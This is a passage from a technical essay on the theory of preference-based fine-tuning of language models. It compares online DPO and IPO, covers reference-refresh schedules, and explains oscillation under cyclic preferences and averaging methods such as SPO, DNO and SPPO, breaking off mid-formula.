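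Few sets of preferences meet this standard. A full set of preferences among n responses contains n(n−1)/2 separate probabilities, but Bradley-Terry scores have only n − 1 adjustable values (*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, 2026). For 100 responses, that is 4,950 probabilities and 99 adjustable values.

A consistent ranking isn't enough either. In the earlier example without a cycle, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the DPO optimum makes A more likely than C by a factor that depends on the source of the pairs:

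| Pairs come from | P(A) / P(C) at the DPO optimum |
|---|---|
| almost only A and C | 7.4 |
| all three responses equally | 57 |
| almost only B, with a few A and C | 3,325 |

In the last row, A and C meet B almost every time, so their scores depend on those matches rather than on the match between A and C.

Online DPO samples from its own policy, which determines which of these answers it reaches. It settles at probabilities of (0.873, 0.028, 0.099) for A, B and C, while offline DPO on evenly sampled pairs gives (0.869, 0.115, 0.015). Both policies favour A about equally, but they rank B and C differently. Online DPO mostly samples A, and C does better against A than B does, so C ends up more likely than B even though B beats C 60% of the time. More labels would not remove this difference, because both results already assume unlimited data.

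In the lopsided cycle, the choice of pairs matters far more. At τ = 0.1, offline DPO on evenly sampled pairs gives response 2 more than 99% of the probability, although response 1 beats it 60% of the time. Online DPO gives response 2 about 34%.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model under a fixed sampling distribution. They draw three responses at random, add up the log-odds of preference around the loop, square the sum and average it over draws. The result is zero exactly when preferences follow the model. Their upper bound on the gap between the lowest loss DPO can reach and the best possible loss has one term for the limits of the scoring model and another for this average. A larger network can shrink only the first term. Even a low loss does not guarantee that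 the preferred response becomes more likely, because DPO's scores track the ratio π/π_ref. Wills and colleagues point out that the preferred response can gain on its rival while both lose probability to other texts.

### Online DPO as online IPO with a quarter of the τ

When score gaps are small, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line, σ(z) ≈ 1/2 + z/4. Putting this into the stationarity condition gives

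p(y ≻ π) ≈ 1/2 + ( s(y) − average score under π ) / 4

so s(y) ≈ 4 p(y ≻ π) plus a constant. Substituting τ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) for s(y) and solving for the policy,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ π) / (τ/4) ), approximately

This is the equation for the regularised equilibrium, with τ/4 in place of τ. The same substitution in the average gradient turns the bracketed term into the one for self-play with penalty τ/4. As long as the gaps stay small, the approximation therefore holds for the direction of the updates as well as the point where they stop, whether the policy is a neural network or a table.

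The lopsided cycle with a uniform reference is a test case for both. The last two columns are numerical solutions to the τ/4 equation and the exact condition.

| τ | Online IPO | Equilibrium at τ/4 | Online DPO, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.326, 0.366, 0.308) | (0.341, 0.432, 0.227) | (0.343, 0.433, 0.224) |
| 0.1 | (0.418, 0.434, 0.148) | (0.536, 0.337, 0.126) | (0.536, 0.337, 0.126) |

At τ = 0.1, the approximation is correct to within about 0.0001. Online DPO makes response 1 the most likely, as it is in the unpenalised equilibrium (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), while online IPO still slightly favours response 2. The best reply to online DPO's policy wins 50.8% of the time, and the best reply to online IPO's policy wins 51.7%.

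The error is small even at τ = 1, but it isn't zero. If online DPO's policy were a regularised equilibrium for some penalty, every pair of responses would imply the same τ. Here the implied values lie between 0.242 and 0.245. So with three or more responses, online DPO generally stops near the equilibria of the regularised game, but not exactly at one.

Lowering τ improved the linear approximation, even though a weaker penalty lets the policy move further. The approximation's accuracy depends on the score gap, which is τ times the change in log-probability ratios. In the lopsided cycle, all three responses keep positive probability at equilibrium, so the log ratios stay moderate and the gaps shrink along with τ. The linear approximation overstates the predicted margin over 1/2 by 8% at a gap of 1 and by 31% at a gap of 2.

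Score gaps are large when some responses are clearly better than others, as in the last rows of the two-response table, because the scores must reproduce strong preferences. They are also large when the reference policy is very far from the equilibrium. To make a response as likely as one that the reference favours by a factor of e^50, the scores need a gap of 5 at τ = 0.1. Texts from a language model can easily differ this much in probability, so the conversion factor of 4 is not reliable for whole responses from a real model.

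For the same sampled pairs, the quarter-τ formula never overestimates how strongly online DPO favours the better response. This is because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the gap between two scores is at least four times the difference in win rate, an inequality that Chen and colleagues use for ranked preferences.

The difference can be large. Suppose the reference policy gives one kind of answer 1% of the time and another kind 99% of the time, and judges prefer the rare kind 99% of the time. At τ = 1, online IPO raises the rare kind's share to about 1.6%, and online DPO raises it to 50%. Whether the larger increase is better depends on how much the developer trusts the judge. IPO limits the damage from an overconfident preference model, whereas DPO's result relies on the reported 0.99 being accurate.

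### What "does not find the equilibrium" means

Calandriello and colleagues conclude that online DPO's average update, unlike online IPO's, is not equivalent to self-play in the regularised game. They are right that the two are not exactly equivalent. At a given τ, online DPO does not stop at the regularised equilibrium unless training has nothing to change. With three or more responses, there may be no other τ that makes the match exact.

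As τ shrinks towards zero, online DPO's stopping point approaches a Nash equilibrium of the game without a penalty. A response that keeps some probability in the limit has a limiting score of zero, because its score is τ times a logarithm that stays finite. A response whose probability vanishes has a limiting score of zero or less. The predicted win rate of each response therefore becomes σ of its own limiting score, which is 1/2 for the responses that remain and at most 1/2 for the rest. By the stationarity condition, these are also the actual win rates, so no response beats the limiting policy more than half the time, as a Nash equilibrium requires. The argument does not need the Bradley-Terry model, and it covers cyclic preferences. At positive τ, the stopping points of both methods are biased, but in the lopsided cycle online DPO's is less biased at each τ in the table.

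Comparing the two losses at equal τ therefore mostly compares penalty strengths. This fits the summarisation sweep, in which online IPO's win rate fell much faster than online DPO's as τ grew. Calandriello and colleagues tried τ at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, and the best value was 1 for online IPO and 5 for online DPO. That ratio of 5 is the closest to 4 that the tested values allow.

Penalty strength does not fully explain the results of that experiment. Online DPO at τ = 5 should behave roughly like online IPO at 1.25, which is close to IPO's best setting, yet online IPO won 60.8% of matches between the two. Large score gaps could explain some of this, as could runs that ended far from the point where they would stop changing. Online DPO came out slightly ahead in a later test by Tiapkin and colleagues, which suggests that the result depends on the model and the settings as much as on the loss.

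A smaller effective penalty also makes repeated training less stable. Chen and colleagues find the same factor of four here, with repeated DPO on the even cycle starting to oscillate at four times the τ at which repeated IPO does.

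## Setting the update so that training settles

Online IPO has a fixed point at the regularised equilibrium and online DPO has one near such an equilibrium, but a policy that starts elsewhere may never get there. When developers train in rounds, the outcome depends on the penalty τ, how closely the reference policy follows the trained policy, and how much of the data comes from the current policy. Some settings make the policy settle, while others make it cycle endlessly when preferences are cyclic or return the same response almost every time when they are not.

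### One update rule for several recipes

Chen and colleagues model repeated IPO with a formula in which every round solves the IPO problem exactly and the result feeds into the next round:

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−α) × π_t(y)^α × exp( p(y ≻ μ_t) / τ )

μ_t = λ π_t + (1 − λ) π_0

Here π_t is the policy at the start of round t, and π_0 is a fixed source of responses, such as an older model. The reference refresh α is 0 when the original reference stays in place and 1 when each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. The on-policy share λ is the fraction of sampled responses that come from the current policy.

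| Recipe | α | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO repeated on the same data | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh samples, original reference | 0 | 1 |
| Old data, previous policy as reference | 1 | 0 |
| Fresh samples, previous policy as reference | 1 | 1 |

The first recipe gives the same policy in every round. The last recipe, with the DPO loss in place of IPO's, is the standard form of iterative DPO as Fu and Xue (2026) describe it in *TPMM-DPO*. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a related method that also draws every pair from the latest policy. However, it returns a policy picked at random from all the rounds, because averaging cancels the rotation that cyclic preferences cause.

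Values of α between 0 and 1 are easy to use because the IPO and DPO losses need only the reference's log-probability for each sampled response. This is α log π_t(y) + (1 − α) log π_ref(y), plus a constant that cancels between winner and loser. The developer has to run a second frozen model over the responses but never has to sample from the mixture.

### Refreshing the reference weakens the penalty

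At a resting point, π_(t+1) and π_t are the same policy π. Collecting the powers of π on one side of the formula gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ μ) / (τ(1 − α)) )

This is also where a run with a fixed reference and penalty τ(1 − α) settles. For example, a run with α = 0.9 and τ = 1 has the same target as one with a fixed reference and τ = 0.1. If λ = 1, that target is the regularised equilibrium for the smaller penalty. If λ is below 1, the target is a best reply to a mixture that still contains old responses, so it is generally not an equilibrium.

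The penalty weakens because the reference carries earlier rounds forward. A preference expressed k rounds ago counts with weight α^k, so the combined effect is that of roughly 1/(1 − α) rounds, and it grows without limit at α = 1. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning with scores. If each round is solved exactly, T rounds with a fully refreshed reference produce the same policy as one round with a penalty T times smaller.

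### Why cyclic preferences make the policy rotate

Let the wins in the even cycle (1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1) have probability 1/2 + a, where the earlier example had a = 0.3. With a uniform reference and a uniform π_0, the uniform mixture is a resting point for all settings. To see whether training returns to it after a small disturbance, write the policy as (1/3 + d1, 1/3 + d2, 1/3 + d3), where the three deviations add up to zero. For small deviations, one round changes the first of them to

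α d1 + (λa/3τ)(d2 − d3)

and the other two follow the same pattern around the cycle.

The second term depends on the other two responses because response 1 gains when response 2 is common and loses when response 3 is. Taken over all three responses, this term is at right angles to the old deviation and √3 × λa/3τ = λa/(τ√3) times as long. By Pythagoras, each round multiplies the size of the deviation by

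√( α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) )

The update matrix has eigenvalues α ± iλa/(τ√3), and the imaginary part produces the rotation. Chen and colleagues prove that when α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) exceeds 1, a run that starts near the uniform mixture oscillates around it and does not converge.

At α = 1, the expression exceeds 1 for every λ above zero, however strong the penalty. Very small steps do not remove the problem. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the policy circles the uniform mixture at a constant KL divergence, and any finite step pushes it outwards.

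*What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) proves a more general result. It studies players who keep a running total of each option's payoff and favour the options with the highest totals, which is the continuous-time counterpart of α = 1. If a series of switches, each profitable for the player who makes it, can lead from any combination of choices to any other, then no part of the strategy space smaller than the whole attracts the players. The even cycle meets this condition. The paper also shows that which outcomes are stable can depend on the sizes of the payoffs as well as the order of the players' preferences.

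Repeated IPO depends on the sizes of the preferences through the margin a. If a judge reports only which response the majority prefers, an 80% preference is recorded as 100%. The margin then rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and training with a fixed reference oscillates once λ/τ exceeds 3.46 instead of 5.77.

The table below shows two runs on the even cycle with a = 0.3, τ = 0.25 and λ = 1. Both start at (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and differ only in α.

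| Round | Fixed reference (α = 0) | Mostly refreshed (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) |
| 2 | (0.30, 0.35, 0.35) | (0.35, 0.26, 0.39) |
| 4 | (0.35, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.25, 0.33, 0.43) |
| 6 | (0.33, 0.34, 0.34) | (0.24, 0.47, 0.29) |
| 8 | (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.40, 0.41, 0.18) |
| 10 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.55, 0.20, 0.25) |

The deviation shrinks by about 30% a round with the fixed reference but grows with α = 0.9. In the second case, response 1 leads at first. Response 3, which beats response 1, overtakes it, response 2 then overtakes response 3, and after ten rounds response 1 is back in front with 55%. The best reply to the policy wins 53% of the time at the start and 60% after round ten.

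### When the rounds must converge

Chen and colleagues also prove that training converges if the update is a contraction, meaning that each round brings any two policies trained with the same settings closer by at least some fixed factor. All runs then end at the same point, whatever policy they start from.

The proof measures the distance between two policies through their log-probabilities, after subtracting each policy's average. The refreshed reference carries over a fraction α of the old distance. The rest comes from the samples. Turning log-probabilities into probabilities at least halves a distance, and the judge's preferences then stretch it by at most ‖P − 1/2‖, where P is the table of all preference probabilities. The norm ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a table of numbers can lengthen a vector. Multiplying by λ and dividing by τ gives the condition

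α + (λ/2τ) ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1

In the even cycle the norm is a√3, or 0.52 when a = 0.3. The convergence condition and the oscillation condition then give these thresholds:

| α | Convergence guaranteed while λ/τ is below | Oscillation proved once λ/τ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 | 5.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 5.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.52 |
| 1 | never | 0 |

Between the two thresholds, a run that starts close enough to the uniform mixture still converges to it, but the theorem doesn't cover runs that start far away. For α = 0 and λ = 1, the thresholds correspond to τ = 0.26, above which convergence is guaranteed, and τ = 0.17, below which the run oscillates.

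The norm is a problem for language models because it can be as large as about K/π with K responses. The paper's bound on the norm for arbitrary preferences, (K − 1)/2, requires λ/τ to be below 4(1 − α)/(K − 1), which is 0.004 for a thousand possible responses and a fixed reference.

We can avoid this dependence on K by measuring distance differently. (This argument and the other calculations below that name no source do not come from the literature.) Let S be the largest change in any log-probability ratio between two policies. To turn one policy into the other, we have to move at most S/4 of the probability. Moving an amount m of the opponent's probability changes the difference between two responses' win rates by at most 2m. So one round turns S into at most αS + (λ/τ)(S/2), and the rounds must converge if

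α + λ/(2τ) < 1, or equivalently τ(1 − α) > λ/2

This holds for any preferences and any number of responses. With a fixed reference and fully on-policy samples, τ above 0.5 is always enough. The condition can be stricter than necessary, since the even cycle with a = 0.3 still settles locally at τ = 0.2, but a developer can apply it without knowing the preferences.

### The same target with smaller steps

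Chen and colleagues conclude that a larger α makes oscillation more likely, and they recommend anchoring more strongly to a fixed reference. This is correct at a fixed τ, but raising α then also weakens the effective penalty τ(1 − α), so it changes the target of training as well as how training approaches it.

Suppose that the developer instead raises τ along with α and keeps τ(1 − α) constant. The update in log-probabilities is then a weighted average of the current policy, with weight α, and the best reply that a fixed reference would give, with weight 1 − α. So refreshing the reference amounts to taking a smaller step towards the same target. In the even cycle with λ = 1, the oscillation condition becomes

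τ(1 − α) < (a/√3) × √( (1 − α)/(1 + α) )

When a = 0.3, a run with a fixed reference oscillates if its penalty is below 0.17, but a run with α = 0.9 oscillates only if its effective penalty is below 0.04.

Each remedy has a drawback on the lopsided cycle (win rates 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7). With a fixed reference, τ = 0.1 and λ = 1, repeated IPO spirals away from its resting point.

| Settings | Where training settles | Win rate of the best reply |
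|---|---|---|
| α = 0, τ = 0.1, λ = 1 | does not settle | – |
| α = 0, τ = 0.2, λ = 1 | (0.35, 0.44, 0.21) | 54.7% |
| α = 0, τ = 0.1, λ = 0.5, π_0 uniform | (0.33, 0.56, 0.11) | 53.5% |
| α = 0.5, τ = 0.2, λ = 1 | (0.42, 0.43, 0.15) | 51.7% |

Doubling τ or halving λ makes training settle, but at a policy that is easier to beat. Setting α = 0.5 and τ = 0.2 keeps the original target, and near it each round removes about a quarter of the remaining error, so the error shrinks tenfold in about eight rounds. Setting α = 0.9 and τ = 1 also keeps the original target, but the same reduction takes about 24 rounds. Every extra round requires new responses and judgments, so a larger α is useful only up to a point.

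Developers who take a few small gradient steps per round, instead of solving each round exactly, similarly move the policy only part of the way to the best reply.

### Ranked preferences and collapse

If the preferences contain no cycle, the same settings push the policy towards one response. Chen and colleagues study strongly transitive preferences. These come with a ranking from best to worst, and for any three responses the top one beats the bottom one at least as often as it beats the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beats the bottom one. (The Bradley-Terry model always produces such preferences.) They prove that after enough rounds with α and λ below 1, the best response has probability at least

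1 − 1 / ( exp( λδ / (2τ(1 − α)) ) − 1 )

where δ is 1 − λ times the smallest difference in win rate between neighbours in the ranking, measured against π_0. (They assume that this difference is positive for all neighbours.) As λ/(τ(1 − α)) grows with λ held fixed, the bound approaches 1. At α = 1 the collapse is complete, and the probability of the best response tends to 1.

Suppose that response 1 beats 2 with probability 0.7, 2 beats 3 with probability 0.7 and 1 beats 3 with probability 0.8. With a uniform reference, τ = 0.5 and λ = 1, repeated IPO settles here:

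| α | Effective penalty τ(1 − α) | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | (0.45, 0.32, 0.23) |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | (0.57, 0.27, 0.15) |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | (0.98, 0.02, 0.00) |

A run with α = 1 reaches 98% after ten rounds and keeps rising. With α below 1, the policy converges to the equilibrium of a game with a weak penalty. That equilibrium is concentrated because response 1 beats the others, not because the policy has become unstable.

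Whether this is a failure depends on the preferences. If response 1 is the only correct answer, the developer wants it returned every time. But if the judge slightly prefers one of many acceptable stories, a policy that always tells that story has lost valuable variety. The judge's errors also matter, because a consistent but wrong preference accumulates over rounds just as a correct one does.

The bound is useful only qualitatively. In this example, with λ = 0.5 and a uniform π_0, it guarantees the best response a probability of 90% only if τ(1 − α) is below 0.009, but the actual probability is 97% even at 0.05. The bound also doesn't account for how the reference ranks the responses, so it applies only when the reference is uniform or already ranks them correctly. Chen and colleagues write that collapse is largely insensitive to the choice of reference, but the resting-point formula includes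 the reference in full whenever α is below 1.

The role of λ is also less clear than the bound suggests. The proof works without λ in the exponent and gives a stronger result. The bound also weakens as λ approaches 1, because δ contains the factor 1 − λ. On-policy sampling changes which opponents the responses are compared with, not the strength of each round's update. When preferences follow a ranking, the higher-ranked response does better against every opponent, so λ affects the degree of concentration only slightly, which is consistent with the simulations.

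### Simulations on human ratings

To test the theory beyond hand-made examples, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four responses each. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five criteria at random and set the preference probability to σ of the difference in scores. This gave 118 cyclic matrices and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They excluded the remaining third, which were neither.

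They ran the repeated IPO formula on every matrix for 3,000 rounds, with a uniform reference and λ = 0.5. On the cyclic matrices, larger values of α and of λ/τ made the policy oscillate more strongly on average, though the strength differed widely between matrices. On the transitive matrices, raising α or λ/τ drove the entropy of the final policy towards zero, meaning that one response received nearly all of the probability.

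λ was fixed in these runs, so the apparent effect of λ/τ is the effect of τ. In separate runs that varied λ, a larger λ strengthened oscillation on the cyclic matrices, as the theory predicts, but slightly raised the entropy on the transitive ones. On-policy sampling therefore seems to cause rotation much more than collapse.

One of their two examples of oscillation conflicts with the theory. They report persistent oscillation on a four-response matrix with α = 0.9 and λ/τ = 0.4, but by the probability-moving argument above, each round on that matrix brings any two policies at least 3% closer together. The run must therefore converge, so the printed setting is probably a misprint. The other example, with α = 0.45 and λ/τ = 8, is consistent with the theory.

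They also repeated the runs with preferences estimated from only five comparisons per pair, and convergence, oscillation and collapse all still appeared. But when the penalty was weak, runs based on the same true preferences differed greatly in when they collapsed and how they oscillated. The estimates stayed fixed within each run, so this experiment did not test the effect of fresh labelling noise in every round.

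These results come from small tables of probabilities, not neural networks. Each prompt had four possible responses, each policy could adjust their probabilities freely, and a solver found the exact solution in every round. Some of the cycles also result from the construction, because judging different pairs of responses by different criteria can produce a cycle, whereas a fixed weighting of the five criteria never would. Even so, only 1.6% of the prompts gave a cyclic matrix, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens on a cycle than of how often cycles occur.

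### Online DPO needs a larger τ

Repeated DPO has the same structure, except that a round's push comes from the scores that best fit the comparisons rather than from the win rates. The factor of four between DPO's scores and the win rates makes the rotation four times as strong near the uniform mixture. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated DPO on the even cycle fails to settle when

α² + 16a²λ²/(3τ²) ≥ 1

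With a = 0.3 and a fixed reference, this happens once λ/τ reaches 1.44, so on-policy training needs τ above about 0.69. With α = 0.9, it needs τ above about 1.6. DPO runs on language models typically use a much smaller τ, such as the 0.1 used by Fu and Xue. By this calculation, such runs would oscillate on the even cycle if developers solved each round exactly.

Online training runs may avoid oscillation in practice for two reasons. Many take their labels from a reward model that scores each response, which rules out cyclic preferences. Also, a round usually consists of one pass over the data at a low learning rate, which moves the policy only part of the way to the exact solution.

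The convergence guarantee for DPO is much weaker than the one for IPO. It requires

α + λ / (τ m² s) < 1

where m is the smallest probability with which the fixed source π_0 contributes any response to the samples, and s is the slope of σ at the largest score gap, which is at most 1/4. For the even cycle with λ = 0.5 and a fixed reference, m is 1/6, and the condition demands τ above 72. Oscillation begins only when τ falls to 0.35. The theorem says nothing about fully on-policy training, where m is zero.

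In the DPO simulations, a smaller τ and a larger λ both strengthened oscillation, but α had little effect, unlike in the IPO runs. Perhaps the rotation was already so strong at the tested values of τ that the α² term hardly mattered. On the transitive matrices, a smaller τ reduced entropy the most, a larger α reduced it somewhat, and a larger λ raised it slightly, as with IPO.

### Fixed and refreshed references in language models

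The main experimental evidence for refreshing the reference comes from Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. They trained offline, on fixed datasets, and either replaced the reference with the current policy at fixed intervals or blended a little of the policy's weights into it at every step. They called these methods trust-region DPO and IPO, because each reference limits the policy to a region around a recent model.

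They argue that because DPO gives a pair less weight as its gap h grows, training may become unable to correct an earlier mistake, such as shifting probability to texts outside the dataset. Replacing the reference resets the gap to zero and restores the full weight. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which deals with models that answer questions about images, adds that a fixed reference works badly when the preferred responses in later training stages are ones the reference almost never produces.

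On Meta's Llama 3 8B base model, refreshing the reference every 32 steps raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 18.2 to 27.7 for DPO and from 14.4 to 28.1 for IPO. The scores without refreshing came from an earlier study, and the runs with refreshing replicated its set-up. In a separate test on a smaller model, refreshing gave higher quality at large KL divergences from the starting model. In the exact theory, refreshing with fixed data only weakens the penalty, so this advantage must come from how a neural network reaches its final policy, which the theory leaves out.

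The useful refresh rate varied widely. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model did worse than plain DPO when the reference changed every 64 steps, losing 51% of comparisons and winning 30%, but did better with intervals of 256 steps or more. Judging from the dataset and batch sizes, that run had about 1,250 steps, so the 64-step interval refreshed the reference about 19 times, compared with about 14 times for the setting that helped Llama 3. On the summarisation data, the best interval was 512 steps, which allowed only one refresh, near the end of the run. Refreshing more often than every 16 steps, or blending 90% of the policy into the reference at each step, made training unstable.

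The evidence therefore supports a handful of refreshes on offline data, which is far from the long on-policy runs in the theory. Gorbatovski and colleagues' blending also differs from Chen and colleagues' α, although Chen and colleagues cite it as a practice their model captures. Chen and colleagues' reference always retains a share of the original model, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues blend the policy into the previous reference, so the original model's share fades. If the blending applied to log-probabilities and every step were exact, ranked preferences would eventually cause complete collapse for any blending weight above zero.

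When preferences are cyclic, a reference that lags behind the policy can help training settle. In the linear calculation for the even cycle, the lagging reference damps the rotation when the blending weight is below 2/3 and the penalty is strong enough.

Fu and Xue trained Llama 3.2-3B for three rounds of iterative DPO, replacing the reference completely each round. A reward model supplied the labels, 10% of which were deliberately reversed. Performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They attribute the fall to label noise that passes from each round's policy into the next reference. Because the reward model scores responses, cycling is an unlikely cause, and a drift towards over-optimised responses fits better. Showing collapse in larger language models would require separate evidence from longer runs.

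One remedy is to build each new reference by merging the parameters of all the policies so far, using learned merging weights. The model trained this way won 68.4% of comparisons with the starting model's responses. When the merging weights were allowed to concentrate on a single checkpoint, the win rate fell to 63.0%. This suggests that keeping older models in the reference helps, though the test covered one small model and three rounds.

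### Choosing the settings

The first setting to choose is the effective penalty τ(1 − α), because it determines how far the final policy can move from the original model. For repeated IPO, exact rounds always converge if this penalty is above λ/2, whatever the preferences. Many developers will want a weaker penalty, and stability then depends on how strong the cycles in the preferences are.

If the policy's favourite responses keep changing in a regular order, raising α and τ together damps the cycling without changing the target. Raising τ alone also works but pulls the policy back towards the reference. Mixing in old samples is also reasonable, but the policy then trains partly against opponents it no longer resembles. If a run with ranked preferences becomes too concentrated, lowering λ is unlikely to help much, and raising τ or lowering α is the better choice.

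Replacing the reference completely in every round is risky for long runs, because the policy has no stable mixture to settle on when preferences are cyclic and can concentrate without limit when they are ranked. Over a few rounds, the developer may want the accumulated reduction in the penalty, which is easy to estimate, since five exact rounds at τ = 1 go about as far as one round at τ = 0.2. Online DPO needs a τ about four times as large as online IPO does for similar stability.

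## Averaging over past policies

When the reference follows the policy completely (α = 1), cyclic preferences keep the policy rotating however strong the penalty is. Several prominent methods use this setting and have proofs that they reach the Nash equilibrium. These proofs are consistent with the rotation because they cover only the average of all the policies that training produces.

### The regret argument

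With on-policy samples and a fully refreshed reference, exact repeated IPO becomes

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η p(y ≻ π_t) ), where η = 1/τ

Computer scientists call this rule multiplicative weights, or Hedge, and η is its step size. The rule uses the original model only as its starting point, so the target is the equilibrium of the game without a penalty.

The proof works through regret, which compares the policies with the best single response in hindsight:

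Reg(T) = max_y Σ_t p(y ≻ π_t) − Σ_t p(π_t ≻ π_t)

In self-play the second sum is T/2, because a policy always ties with itself. The average of p(y ≻ π_t) over the T rounds equals p(y ≻ π̄), where π̄ is the mixture that picks one of the T policies at random for each response. Dividing by T and doubling therefore gives

2 max_y p(y ≻ π̄) − 1 = 2 Reg(T) / T

The left side is the duality gap of the mixture, so the mixture approaches the equilibrium for any method whose regret grows more slowly than T. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, prove the same identity for a broader class of zero-sum games with many players.

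For multiplicative weights, the regret bound takes two steps. (The calculations in this section that name no source follow directly from the update rule.) Let Z_t be the number that rescales round t's probabilities to sum to 1. Multiplying all the updates together gives

log( π_(T+1)(y) / π_1(y) ) = η Σ_t p(y ≻ π_t) − Σ_t log Z_t

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the left side is at most log( 1/π_1(y) ). The win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2 under π_t, so Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, says that log Z_t is at most η/2 + η²/8. Rearranging, no response y with a starting probability of at least e^(−L) can push the gap above

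2L/(ηT) + η/4

The best fixed step size is √(8L/T), which gives a gap of at most √(2L/T). With three equally likely responses, L is log 3, and 220 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.1. For a language model, a particular 500-token text might have a starting log-probability of −500. L is then 500, and the same guarantee against that text requires 100,000 rounds.

### A good mixture of bad policies

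The even cycle shows that we can conclude little from this about any one policy. The run below uses η = 2 and starts at (0.40, 0.30, 0.30).

| Round | Policy | Best reply wins | Mixture of all earlier policies | Best reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.23, 0.40, 0.37) | 54% | (0.33, 0.29, 0.38) | 51.6% |
| 20 | (0.52, 0.21, 0.27) | 60% | (0.34, 0.34, 0.32) | 50.9% |
| 30 | (0.10, 0.51, 0.38) | 58% | (0.33, 0.30, 0.37) | 51.2% |
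| 40 | (0.76, 0.14, 0.10) | 68% | (0.33, 0.36, 0.31) | 51.3% |

The mixture stays close to uniform while the policies swing more and more widely around it. The mixture stops improving after about round 20. This is consistent with the bound, whose η/4 term shrinks only if the step size does.

The divergence of the uniform policy u from the current policy, KL(u ‖ π_t), measures the outward drift. Because u wins half the time against every response in this cycle, each round changes this divergence by exactly log Z_t − η/2, which is positive unless every response has the same win rate. The regret proof bounds this increase by η²/8 per round. That is small enough for the mixture to converge when η is small, but the increases accumulate in the individual policies.

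*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that when players learn from sampled play instead of exact win rates, their actual play still concentrates near deterministic strategies, even in games like rock-paper-scissors where the equilibrium is an even mixture. In its experiment with ten strategies per player, regret grew only at about the rate √t, so the time-averaged strategies still approached equilibrium.

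### SPO: the win rate as a reward

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* turned the regret argument into a training method called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). Its main theorem is that when a single learner with vanishing regret plays against its own current policy, the resulting mixture of its policies has a duality gap of at most 2 Reg(T)/T. Earlier work trained two opponents against each other, but SPO needs only one learner because, in a symmetric game, two copies that start identically and see the same results stay identical.

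The theorem assumes that the learner sees exact win rates and that the set of policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of allowed policies is also allowed. An extension handles single comparisons instead of exact win rates, but only for a finite set of options. It also requires the learner to try each option with some minimum probability, which a language model cannot do for every possible text.

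The practical version replaces multiplicative weights with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It rewards each attempt with its win rate against a queue of recent attempts, usually 10 to 100. For language models, the paper proposes sampling several responses per prompt and rewarding each with its win rate against the others, but it doesn't test this. The theoretical algorithm returns the mixture, while the practical one returns the policy that performs best on validation data.

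All the experiments use small choice problems and simulated robots. On cyclic preferences over three options, SPO matched the equilibrium almost exactly, whereas training with a learned reward model usually led to choosing one option. Those runs lasted 50 million steps, and the reported figure is the average choice over the whole run. In the other cyclic test, a simulated four-legged robot walked across a plane, and each attempt lost to attempts that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of its own. The equilibrium spreads evenly over all directions. The robot's direction kept rotating during training, so it matched the equilibrium only on average. This is direct evidence of a neural network cycling as the theory predicts.

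### DNO and SPPO: fitting the update to a language model

Two methods from 2024 fit each multiplicative-weights step by regression, which makes it practical for a language model. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Direct Nash Optimization*, uses pairs. Let Δ = p(y ≻ π_t) − p(y' ≻ π_t) be the difference between two responses' win rates against the current policy, and let h be the usual gap, measured relative to π_t. The loss is

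−σ(Δ) log σ(τh) − σ(−Δ) log σ(−τh)

with its minimum at τh = Δ, which is the multiplicative-weights step. (Their η is τ here.) DNO's target avoids ordinary DPO's factor of four, and it is also consistent around any loop, because each win rate belongs to one response.

Rosset and colleagues prove a theorem for a single round. If the model can represent the ideal update and its log-probability ratios are bounded, the squared distance between the learned policy and the ideal one shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of pairs. The constant depends on how well the sampled pairs cover the responses that matter. For convergence to the equilibrium, they cite the SPO theorem and expect the errors from each round to add up, but they do not prove this.

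The version they ran is iterative DPO using the previous policy as the reference, with hard win-or-lose labels. They justify the hard labels by training only on pairs with a large margin, for which σ(Δ) should be near 1. But Δ cannot exceed 1, and σ(1) is only 0.73, so they also have to rescale the win rates and τ.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed SPPO, which despite the shared name is a separate method from SPO. It drops the pairs and regresses each response's log-probability ratio on its own win rate:

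( log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − η( p̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ) )²

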